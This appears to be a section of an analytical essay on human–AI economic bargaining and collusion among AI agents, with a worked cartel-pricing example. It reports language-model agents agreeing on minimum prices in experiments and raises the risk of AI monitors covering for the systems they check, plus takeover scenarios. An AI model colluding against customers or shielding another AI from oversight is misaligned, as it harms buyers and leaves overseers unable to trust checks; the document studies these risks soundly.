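There are reasons to think humans could keep gaining. Mohseni cites the economics writer Noah Smith, who argues that well-paid human jobs could survive even if AI is better at every task, because the amount of AI is limited. The economists Acemoglu and Restrepo suggest that new tasks for people may keep appearing. If so, AI might never become fully independent.

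Mohseni replies that it is not enough for humans to be useful, because what they add must be worth more than the share they need. This is fair, but that share may be small. If AI made resources 20 times as productive for humans instead of 3 times, humans would need only a 5% share to match their baseline. Both sides could then gain at levels of independence up to 95%, although humans would still need enough bargaining power to get their share.

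Growth of this kind lets an AI satisfy humans while giving up little, but it doesn't give an indifferent AI a reason to do so. The takeover objection discussed earlier has the same basis. However, an AI that can get what it wants elsewhere has less reason to take what humans have, so the disagreement is partly about whether its goals would ever be satisfied. There is also a limit to how far technology can reduce people's need for land, food and energy.

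Law could also protect humans. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that a law all parties accept matters more than shared values, and that people could live on income from what they own. In the model, a legal system helps by leaving the AI worse off if it attacks. This works only as long as someone can enforce the law against the AI. Mohseni points out that if only another AI can do so, humans depend on that AI's values.

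A partner's usefulness can protect it, but that protection can end when a substitute appears. Mitochondria have lived inside much larger cells for a very long time, but the single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria after acquiring another way to do what it had needed them for. Similarly, most of the horse population in the United States disappeared after tractors and motor vehicles replaced horses.

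The model is most convincing as a warning that peaceful agreements between humans and AI need not leave humans better off. It gives much less reason to expect a particular outcome, because nobody knows how independence, the losses from conflict and human needs will change.

Even when an AI depends on humans, the people it depends on may not benefit. If several identical groups can supply what it needs, they will undercut one another until whichever one supplies the AI gains nothing from the deal. Mohseni notes that a coalition controlling the supply could avoid this. But when sellers form such a coalition against ordinary customers, the customers are usually the ones who need protection.

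### What collusion costs

Hammond and colleagues describe collusion as generally secretive cooperation between some parties at the expense of others. Suppose buyers want 100 − p units of a product at a price of p, and each unit costs 10 to make. Competition between identical sellers pushes the price down to 10. If the sellers all agree to act as one seller, they earn the most by charging 55.

| | Price of 10 | Price of 55 | Change |
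|---|---|---|---|
| Units sold | 90 | 45 | −45 |
| Sellers' profit | 0 | 2,025 | +2,025 |
| Buyers' gain | 4,050 | 1,012.5 | −3,037.5 |
| Total | 4,050 | 3,037.5 | −1,012.5 |

The buyers' gain is the difference between what the units are worth to them and what they pay. At a price of 10, this difference ranges from 90 down to 0 and averages 45 over 90 units. At 55, it averages 22.5 over 45 units.

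Of the 3,037.5 that buyers lose, 2,025 goes to the sellers. The other 1,012.5 is lost because buyers no longer get 45 units that were worth more to them than they cost to make. Every seller gains from the agreement, so a researcher who measured only the sellers' payoffs would record it as successful cooperation.

The buyers still gain 1,012.5 compared with not buying, so collusion need not push anybody below their solo baseline. The buyers are worse off only compared with the competitive price. They could in principle pay the sellers 2,500 to return to a price of 10, which would leave both sides better off, but thousands of separate buyers would struggle to organise this.

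Unlike in the Cournot merger that lost money, no outside firm remains here to expand its output, but the sellers in the agreement can still undercut each other. With n sellers, each earns 2,025/n per round, but one that charges slightly less than 55 can take almost the whole 2,025. If the others respond by charging 10 forever, the deviator earns nothing afterwards. Keeping to the agreement is worthwhile if the chance of another round is at least 1 − 1/n, which is 2/3 for three sellers and 7/8 for eight.

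### Pricing by language models

Anthropic tested groups of three to eight agents in a pricing game of this type. All the agents paid the same wholesale price, and each aimed to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. In the first round, one agent wrote that a price war "just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

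Anthropic then removed all direct communication. The agents could still see a public board of listings, and they matched one another's prices to the penny. Anthropic also calls this collusion, but it is weaker evidence than the written agreements, because identical sellers in a competitive market would all charge the wholesale price, so their prices would match too. Matching harms buyers only if it keeps prices above that level, and Anthropic gives no prices or profits for either version of the experiment. The experiment is therefore good evidence that agents will agree to fix prices when they can talk, but it does not measure how much this would cost buyers.

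In the bidding experiment by Yao and colleagues described earlier, groups of more than two agents moved towards lower bids only when they could see one another's individual bids. Hiding sellers' individual prices from one another might therefore hinder collusion, but this is hard in a market where customers need to compare prices.

Similarity between agents may help them coordinate on a price without discussing it, but it can also hurt them. Anthropic found that agents in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with communication all settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards.

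Programs can collude even if they are not language models and their developers did not intend it. Hammond and colleagues cite theoretical and empirical work in which much simpler pricing algorithms sometimes learned to collude because it was profitable. They note that existing laws may not cover such cases, partly because it is hard to say that a simple algorithm intended to collude. The legal distinction between explicit collusion, where firms communicate, and tacit collusion, where they don't, may also be hard to apply to agents that can signal in ways people would not notice.

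Collusion can also harm outsiders who are not customers. Hammond and colleagues point out that several approaches to AI safety rely on AI systems not cooperating, such as having one system check another's work. If the two systems learned to cover for each other, both might score well while the people relying on the check lost its protection.
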